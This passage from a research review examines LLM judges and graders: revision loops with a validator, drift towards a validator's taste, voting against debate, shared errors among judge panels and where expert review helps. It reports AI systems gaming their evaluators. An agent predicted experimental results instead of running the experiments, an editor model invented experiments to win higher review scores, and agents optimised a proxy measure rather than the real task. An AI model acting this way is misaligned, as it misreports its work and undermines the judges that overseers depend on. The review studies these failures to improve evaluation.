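The low correlations between the judge's scores and the attorney's matter more than the judge's overrating. If the judge overrated every draft by 1.85 points, the excess would cancel out in a comparison of drafts before and after revision. But its scores for the claims, which define what a patent protects, had almost no relation to the attorney's, so a rise in those scores is little evidence of better claims. A rise in the scores for figures and disclosure is more likely to reflect an improvement the attorney would also notice.

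*Vibe Patenting* has no attorney scores for the same drafts before and after guided revision, which would answer the question more directly. It also relied on one attorney, whose scores may reflect personal taste.

Some gains remain when a different grader scores the work. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that revision guided by a judge improved answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions, as scored by a separate model. But that model was also an LLM and could share some of the judge's preferences.

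### Complaints that disappeared without a repair

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which LLMs wrote, reviewed and revised papers. The study used 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, and a research agent wrote counterparts on the same topics. Papers whose review scores averaged below 6 out of 10 went back for revision with their reviews, up to five times.

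The first revision raised the average score from all three reviewing models. Papers by people gained 0.26 to 0.30 points, and papers by LLMs gained 0.27 to 0.43. Some of the gain would probably have occurred without revision. Li, Gu and colleagues had chosen human papers that scored below 6 with all three models, and papers picked for unusually low scores tend to score higher the second time.

They also checked whether the revisions fixed anything. For 22 papers, they had GPT-5 separate the complaints that reviewers repeated after revision from those that disappeared. Of the 230 that disappeared, 56 were requests for things that rewriting can't supply, such as new baselines. Two annotators found that the revisions had addressed 81 of the other 174, or 47%.

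Some of the improvement was therefore real. But 93 complaints that rewriting could have resolved disappeared without being resolved, as did the 56 that required new work. The revisions had fixed the faults behind only about 35% of the complaints that disappeared. A grading validator may likewise stop flagging a fault that is still in the assessment.

The papers that still scored low in the last round were mostly about risks and limitations, such as audits of bias, analyses of how models fail, and studies of attacks. GPT-5.5 gave this group an average of 5.00 before revision and 4.75 after the fifth revision. Human reviewers had given these papers averages between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several. The flat scores alone are weak evidence, because Li, Gu and colleagues identified the group after seeing which papers stayed low.

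A better comparison paired each paper on limitations with one that proposed a new method and had the same human score. The three models scored the papers on limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. If the pairs included the papers already known to have stayed low, that selection would explain part of the gap. If the rest is real, it reflects a taste in subject matter, which a revision can't satisfy without changing what the paper is about. The equivalent in grading would be a validator that keeps sending back high grades for one kind of essay to be revised, however well the assessor defends them.

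The models also favoured LLM-written prose. They scored LLM-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points above the human ones, even though the agent that wrote them had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. For the 15 pairs with the largest gap in favour of the LLM's paper, human annotators chose the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the LLM's in 33.3%. Those were extreme cases, so the figures don't measure how often people and models disagree in general. When an LLM rewrote 40% of a human paper without altering its results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Alexander's graders similarly favoured their own writing by about 9 percentage points.

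### How far authors can tune a paper to its reviewer

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tried to raise automated review scores. They took 984 papers submitted to computational linguistics conferences, about a third of them rejected, and ran ten rounds of review and editing on each. The same model, Qwen3.6-35B, did both the reviewing and the editing. In one arrangement, it could make only cosmetic edits; in another, its instructions neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes; and in a third, it could invent evidence. As a control, the model reviewed the unedited papers ten times.

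| Arrangement | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Neutral instructions | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Invention allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic editing, but they also rose for more than a quarter of papers in the control, which had no edits. Editing therefore increased the share of rising scores by only nine percentage points. The effect was still statistically significant, and it was larger for rejected papers, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

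The editor's inventions, mostly descriptions of experiments that nobody had run, brought no further advantage. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions made the papers inconsistent and that later reviews penalised this. The reviewing model favoured clearer, tidier papers but did not reward every addition. Because no person reviewed the edited versions, the experiment can't show whether the edits made the papers easier to follow or only matched the model's preferences.

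*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect from a single rewrite. Two GPT models rewrote 60 ICLR papers after reading an automated review. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer. The rewriters added hedges such as "may", praise such as "robust", and sometimes interpretations that the results didn't support. The average similarity between two papers also rose, from 0.497 to 0.529. For their neutral arrangement, Hatzel and colleagues adapted this study's rewriting prompt by removing instructions that could lead to deeper changes, and found no significant effect.

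Longer optimisation can make the problem worse. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly revised code to raise an easily computed performance measure. The measure improved but the real task did not in 26.4% of cases after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. A grading loop differs in that it seeks a model's approval rather than a higher test score, and it rarely runs for more than a few rounds.

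### Would ratings and labels drift too?

Ratings and labels can drift as these documents did only if the validator's taste differs from the standard behind the reference labels. The assessor must also be able to satisfy that taste, either by following the criticism or by trying again until something passes. Both conditions are plausible, but an assessor choosing between "valid" and "invalid" can only keep its label or switch, whereas an author can change a document in many small ways to please a reviewer.

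Unlike the grade, the explanation is free text, so an assessor may get a grade accepted by rewriting only the explanation. Accuracy then stays the same, but the explanation becomes a worse guide to how the assessor reached the grade, and a grade that deserved suspicion now comes with a rationale written to satisfy the validator.

Severity is the easiest kind of taste to see in ratings. In Baumann and colleagues' data, GPT reviewers gave papers an average of 7.3 out of 10, Claude reviewers 6.1 and people 4.3. If the final grades in a loop closely followed the validator's taste, replacing a GPT validator with a Claude one could lower the average by more than a point.

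A validator's preference for a certain range of grades is harder to spot. Suppose four essays deserve 2, 4, 6 and 8, but the validator objects to extreme grades and the final grades are 4, 4, 6 and 6. The average is still 5, but the loop no longer separates the worst essay from the second worst. This differs from the assessor's own drift towards its default ratings because replacing the validator would change the range.

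Such compression can even lower the average error. In one of Wahi's loops, a model rewrote another model's instructions for rating code from 1 to 5, and software kept the version whose ratings came closest to the reference scores. One rewrite deleted the whole rubric. The rating model's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop kept the broken instructions. A developer checking for drift should therefore compare the spread and ranking of the grades as well as their average.

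A validator's taste in reasoning could reduce accuracy by leading it to send back correct assessments. For example, a validator that expects explanations to go through the rubric point by point might send back a correct grade because its explanation starts from the essay's main argument. The grade could then change in revision, even though the validator objected only to the presentation.

### Swapping the validator

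The direct test for drift is to change the validator and keep everything else the same. The developer saves one set of first-pass assessments and runs the loop on it twice, once with validator A and once with validator B, using the same assessor, rubric, prompts and limit on rounds. Each validator also grades every item without seeing the assessor's work, which shows the grades it would give on its own. The reference labels stay fixed.

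For ratings, the developer can then estimate *k* in

final grade with A − final grade with B = *k* × (A's own grade − B's own grade).

The choice of validator hardly matters when *k* is near 0, but the final grades follow the validator's view when *k* is near 1. In the earlier averaging example, the assessor's first grade was 8, validator A's view was 5, and two rounds brought the grade down to 5.75. If validator B agrees with the 8, its loop leaves the grade at 8. The final grades then differ by 2.25 and the validators' views by 3, so *k* is 0.75. In this averaging model, when both loops run for *t* rounds, *k* equals 1 − (1 − *w*)ᵗ, where *w* is the fraction of the gap that the assessor closes in each round, so *k* rises with more rounds. For labels, the developer can take the items on which A and B disagree and count how often the final label changes with the validator.

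Each loop should run at least twice, because some grades will differ by chance. More than half of the unedited papers in *Review Arcade* received a different score when the same model reviewed them again. A difference between validators is evidence of influence only if it exceeds the difference between repeated runs.

The reference labels then show whether that influence helps or harms accuracy.

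| Final assessments with A and B | Compared with first-pass accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | Both more accurate | Both validators help, and their tastes matter little |
| Nearly the same | Neither more accurate | Revision has little effect, or the validators share a taste |
| Each close to its own validator's view | Only one more accurate | The result depends on choosing the better validator |
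| Each close to its own validator's view | Neither more accurate | Revision pulls assessments towards taste |

Different validators may well share a taste. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that models trained to please a judge made about as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes became more persuasive. For the smallest model, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 89%, and the effect extended to judges that weren't used in the training. A revision loop without training may have a weaker effect, but two validators could still approve the same wrong grade. Swapping one validator for the other would not expose that error on its own, so the reference labels have to come from people who haven't seen either model's work. The labels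 for the tutoring messages don't meet this requirement, because Gemini helped to create them.

The two validators should also be about equally capable. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had several judges compare expert human writing with a model's. Qwen3.5-27B rated the model's stories and encyclopedia articles above the human ones, while the stronger judges preferred the human writing. Swapping a strong validator for a weak one would therefore change ability as well as taste.

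Baumann and colleagues came closest to this design by having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the rewritten papers. Scores rose with all three reviewers, but usually more with the GPT models, which suggests that the rewrites suited a taste the models partly share. GPT models also did all the rewriting, so the GPT reviewers may have favoured prose from their own family. The papers also have no reference labels, so the experiment can't establish whether a validator would pull a grader's final marks away from the right answer.

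## Do independent assessments combined afterwards do better?

The main alternative to the revision loop is to have several models assess the same item separately, so that no validator influences their assessments. The developer then averages the ratings, takes a majority vote on the labels, or passes disagreements to a person or another model.

A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of model calls. In the earlier example of 1,000 assessments, the loop needed 2,360 calls: 1,000 first-pass assessments, 1,000 checks, 180 revisions and 180 second checks. The same number of calls would allow two or three separate assessments of each item.

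For ratings, the nearest comparison comes from the strict and lenient judges of Korean essays. Averaging their independent scores would have come closer to the human average than their consensus after four rounds of discussion, and would have taken a fifth as many calls.

### Averaging removes only the errors that differ

Suppose an essay deserves a 7 and three models grade it separately. All three misread the same line of the rubric, which lowers each grade by one point. The models also make individual errors of +0.9, −0.6 and −0.3, so their grades are 6.9, 5.4 and 5.7, which average 6.0. Averaging has cancelled the individual errors but not the shared one.

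Individual errors rarely cancel so neatly, but their effect shrinks as the number of graders grows. If *b* is the shared error, *v* the variance of each grader's own error and *n* the number of graders, then

expected squared error of the average = *b*² + *v*/*n*.

With *b* = 1 and *v* = 2.25, the expected squared error is 3.25 for one grader, 1.75 for three and 1.25 for nine. Adding more graders cannot bring it below 1.

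Votes on labels behave the same way. If three models each get 80% of yes/no labels right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three are instead wrong on the same 10% of items and make independent mistakes on the rest, with each still right 80% of the time overall, the majority is right 87% of the time. Adding more voters that are wrong on those same items cannot raise that above 90%.

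### A plain vote against a debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much of the benefit of discussion between models comes from combining several answers. Five copies of a small model answered seven sets of questions. Six sets tested arithmetic, reasoning or knowledge, and the seventh asked for preference labels, which are assessments. The researchers either took a majority vote on the first answers or had the copies read one another's answers and revise their own for two, three or five rounds before the vote.

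| Model | One copy | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did better even though it used five answers per question, compared with 15 for a two-round debate in which all five copies revise. But for Qwen, voting's lead comes entirely from the arithmetic set, where it scored 99% and the best debate scored 84%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. Debate sometimes scored slightly higher on the preference labels, but every arrangement scored between 44% and 54% there, so that set is weak evidence about labelling.

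Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model. Each agent starts with a stock of counters spread over the possible answers, and it gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the counters. After each round, it adds one counter for every answer it has seen. Let *S* be the number of counters, *p* the share on the right answer, *m* the number of answers the agent sees and *q* the probability that each of them is right. Then

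expected new share on the right answer = (*Sp* + *mq*) ÷ (*S* + *m*).

If *q* equals *p*, the expected share stays at *p*. For example, if an agent has six of its ten counters on the right answer, then on average three of the next five answers will be right, which gives nine counters out of 15, still 60%. This makes the share a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. A single debate may move the agent towards the right answer or away from it, but the average change is zero.

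A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual agents. If five agents each have an independent 60% chance of being right on a yes/no question, the majority is right 68% of the time. Debate can reduce this gain because agents that copy one another no longer make independent errors.

The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, and that the answers an agent sees are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. A revision loop can break both assumptions. The expected share rises if the validator is more accurate than the assessor (*q* exceeds *p*) and falls if it is less accurate. A validator may also point to a line of the rubric that the assessor can check.

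Choi and colleagues broke the neutrality by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with about 71% in the ordinary debate. Freezing right answers requires an answer key, so they also tried two rules that don't. Under one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. Under the other, they adopted that majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules raised accuracy to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

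Other researchers have proved that debate can help under different assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence is even mildly correlated with being right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar result for agents trained to criticise what they read in a way that favours the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites both the neutral result and a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions.

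These results all indicate that discussion needs something that favours right answers over wrong ones. Graders may lack it, since the models that revised film ratings could barely tell which ratings were wrong. The task also matters. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), procedures that required agreement improved results by 2.8% on knowledge tasks, while voting improved them by 13.2% on reasoning tasks.

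### How many votes a panel really has

The statistician's measure of shared mistakes is the correlation between errors, written ρ. It is 0 if one judge's error says nothing about whether another is wrong, and 1 if the judges are always wrong on the same items. A panel of *n* judges with average correlation ρ contains about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. As the panel grows, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

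In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

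The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set of the same kind, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. Kohli also tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's typical errors. Across all the tests, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

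Kohli's comparison with the best judge puts voting at a disadvantage, because identifying that judge requires reference labels, and a different model was best on each of these two sets. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first set, so a developer who picked one at random would have gained 4.5 points on average by using the panel instead, with nine calls per item rather than one. Kohli also drew two-thirds of the items from the groups on which people disagreed more. When nine models choose the reading that a large minority of people preferred, they may not have misread anything, so these items overstate how often models share clear mistakes.

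Better models don't solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. The table shows the results on 400 pairs. The frontier models are GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three versions of Gemini.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority vote |
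|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and open together | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three companies, yet their errors coincided more than those of the small models, and voting added only about one point to their average accuracy. Adding five weak judges to the six frontier models doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to and made the vote slightly more accurate, but the three strongest models did better without the weak judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the frontier models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%. Whether to add a weaker but different judge therefore depends on how much weaker it is.

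Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in answers to exam questions, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. They measured how much more the models agreed than their accuracy alone would produce, counting two wrong answers as agreement only if they were the same wrong answer.

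Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a Llama model right on 67%, but the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the Qwen model's 41%. Lu and colleagues found that a validator from another model family can help. However, models from different companies may still make similar errors.

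The cheapest way to form a panel is to ask one model the same question several times. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose from 46.3% for one verdict to 47.5% for a vote of three and 48.2% for a vote of five. This is a poor test of voting, because the model was right less than half the time on a two-way choice, so even independent votes would not have helped. The correlations are better evidence, because a calculation that assumed independent errors typically missed the panels' accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points, while one that used the measured correlation missed by less than one point.

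Yang, Hou and Yang saw much larger changes when two judges debated. Pairing Qwen3-4B with the stronger GLM-5.1 raised accuracy by 24 points between the first round and the final verdict, to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so using it without the debate would have worked just as well. Part of the rise may not come from discussion, because the software counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for the first option. It did not record how often this happened.

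### When to overrule a majority

When most of a panel makes the same mistake, a dissenter may be right. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, looked for such cases in 1,754 exam-style questions. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered separately, debated for two rounds and then voted. The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them, about one in four. Always siding with the dissenter would lower accuracy, but doing so in only those 175 cases would raise it from 74.3% to 84.3%.

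He, Qiao and colleagues trained a small conventional classifier to recognise correct dissenters from 22 features of each debate, including how often the models changed position, whether the dissenter held firm, and how much endorsement each side received. The classifier overruled the majority 48 times and was right 39 times, a net accuracy gain of 1.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o judged the same debates, it found 70 correct dissenters but also overturned 94 correct majorities, a net loss of 1.4 points.

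An arbiter is worth having only if it is right in more than half of its interventions, and GPT-4o was right in 43%. The same threshold applies to a second model that settles disputes between graders. He, Qiao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have overlooked the same things as the majority, but it may instead have intervened too readily.

The classifier's gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose its threshold for each set of questions using the same predictions they scored. With one threshold for all six sets, the gain was 1.1 points. The method also needs labelled examples, a full debate on every question and a GPT-4o call for some of the features. He, Qiao and colleagues tested the method on answering questions rather than grading, and a grading project would have to train its own classifier on graded work.

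### Keeping a validator without showing it too much

A developer who wants a validator's objections can still limit what the validator knows about the first model's work. The simplest way is to start a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of work, the same set Song used to compare model families. The table gives the reviewer's F1 scores under four conditions. F1 penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

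| What the reviewer had in front of it | F1 |
|---|---|
| The work alone, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation that produced the work | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and a first review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically reliable over repeated runs. Song first reported that a fresh session beat all three alternatives, but withdrew the wider claim after finding that it rested on one run and that the records of another run could not be trusted. The remaining finding is that a second review works better in a fresh session than as a continuation of the first. Language may also have affected this comparison, because the fresh sessions reviewed in English and the continued ones in Korean.

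A fresh review takes one extra session of about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 or more for the conversation that produced the work. The fresh reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors, and about two-thirds of its objections matched none of them. Song's reviewers checked documents and code, and nobody revised the work afterwards. A grading validator in a fresh session would still need the student's work and the rubric, because its objections get worse without them.

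Blind re-grading goes further by hiding the first grade from the second grader. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, used it to check a system that examines students by typed conversation. One model interviews the student while another, hidden from the student, updates its assessment after every message and then awards one of four grades. After the course, Claude Fable 5, a model from a different family, graded the transcripts without seeing the original grades. It gave the same grade as the original system in 35% of 40 attempts and came within one grade in 80%. The original system awarded the top grade 20 times and the blind grader twice.

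Challen and Zilles then had GPT-5.2, which had given the original grades, re-grade the full transcripts. It matched Claude 65% of the time and its own original grades only about a third of the time. Most of the gap between Claude's grades and the original ones therefore came from grading during the conversation rather than afterwards, and little came from the change of model. The original system often credited students for points that the interviewer had drawn out with leading questions. It gave the top grade to a simulated student who knew everything but volunteered nothing, although the rubric allowed at most the second-highest.

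A revision loop might have hidden this problem, because a validator that joined the conversation turn by turn could have made the same mistake. Disagreement between blind grades revealed the problem but did not show which grade was right in each case. The two authors re-graded ten transcripts and agreed with each other on six.

The median exam cost $0.27 for about 20 model calls. A single reading of the finished transcript should add only a fraction of that, and the greater demand is on human time. Challen and Zilles plan to send disagreements to the instructor. At the rates they measured, the instructor would review 26 of the 40 attempts if they sent every mismatch, or eight if they sent only gaps of two grades or more.

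### Where expert time helps most

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement to decide which items experts should look at. Six models from different companies separately labelled 6,595 remarks by maths tutors, using an early codebook that set out 30 labels and the rules for applying them. Two education experts then helped to improve the codebook. They checked and edited changes that a model had proposed, answered a model's questions about unclear rules, and labelled disputed remarks without seeing the models' labels, giving reasons for their choices. A model turned the experts' answers and reasoned labels into new rules.

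The table shows how often the six models' combined labels matched the experts' on 4,032 other remarks.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts checked the model's changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
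| Experts' own revision over six months | about 300 hours | 57.8% |

The experts achieved almost nothing by checking a model's proposals, the task most like a validator's, and achieved the most by judging the material directly. The comparison is not entirely fair, because checking took a third of the time and covered only 12 rules, while the experts' labels led to changes in 24. The experts also labelled last, after two rounds of practice on the same codebook. They had already spent six months on the project, so a newcomer could not expect the same result from 2.8 hours.

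The experts revised the rules rather than individual labels, so their work can improve every label the models produce afterwards. However, experts who review only the items on which models disagree will miss the mistakes that all the models share. In Kohli's experiment, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on about 29 of them. A project that sends disputes to experts should therefore also send them a random sample of the items on which its models agree.

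Researchers can also use expert labels to calibrate a judge before it grades anything. Wahi tried this with the code-rating model from the earlier example, comparing its ratings with reference ratings for 54 code directories. Four successive changes to the prompt, including stricter definitions and caps on the score for known faults, did not raise exact agreement above its starting level of 46.3%. Making the model write its reasons before its rating then raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi treats this as the one change that worked, but the gain was three directories, from 25 matches to 28.

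Wahi tuned the judge on 15 directories and reached 80% agreement on them, but the same prompt reached only 51.9% on all 54. That implies about 41% on the other 39. The judge may have fitted the small tuning set too closely. The labels may also differ, because senior engineers rated only 15 directories and a model calibrated on their ratings labeled the rest.

Calibration requires experts to label examples and another run of the judge for each change, and some of the labels must be held out of the tuning. The same labels can help choose how to combine several judges. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples from each of eight fact-checking datasets to choose among four voting rules, and the selection program picked the plain majority every time.
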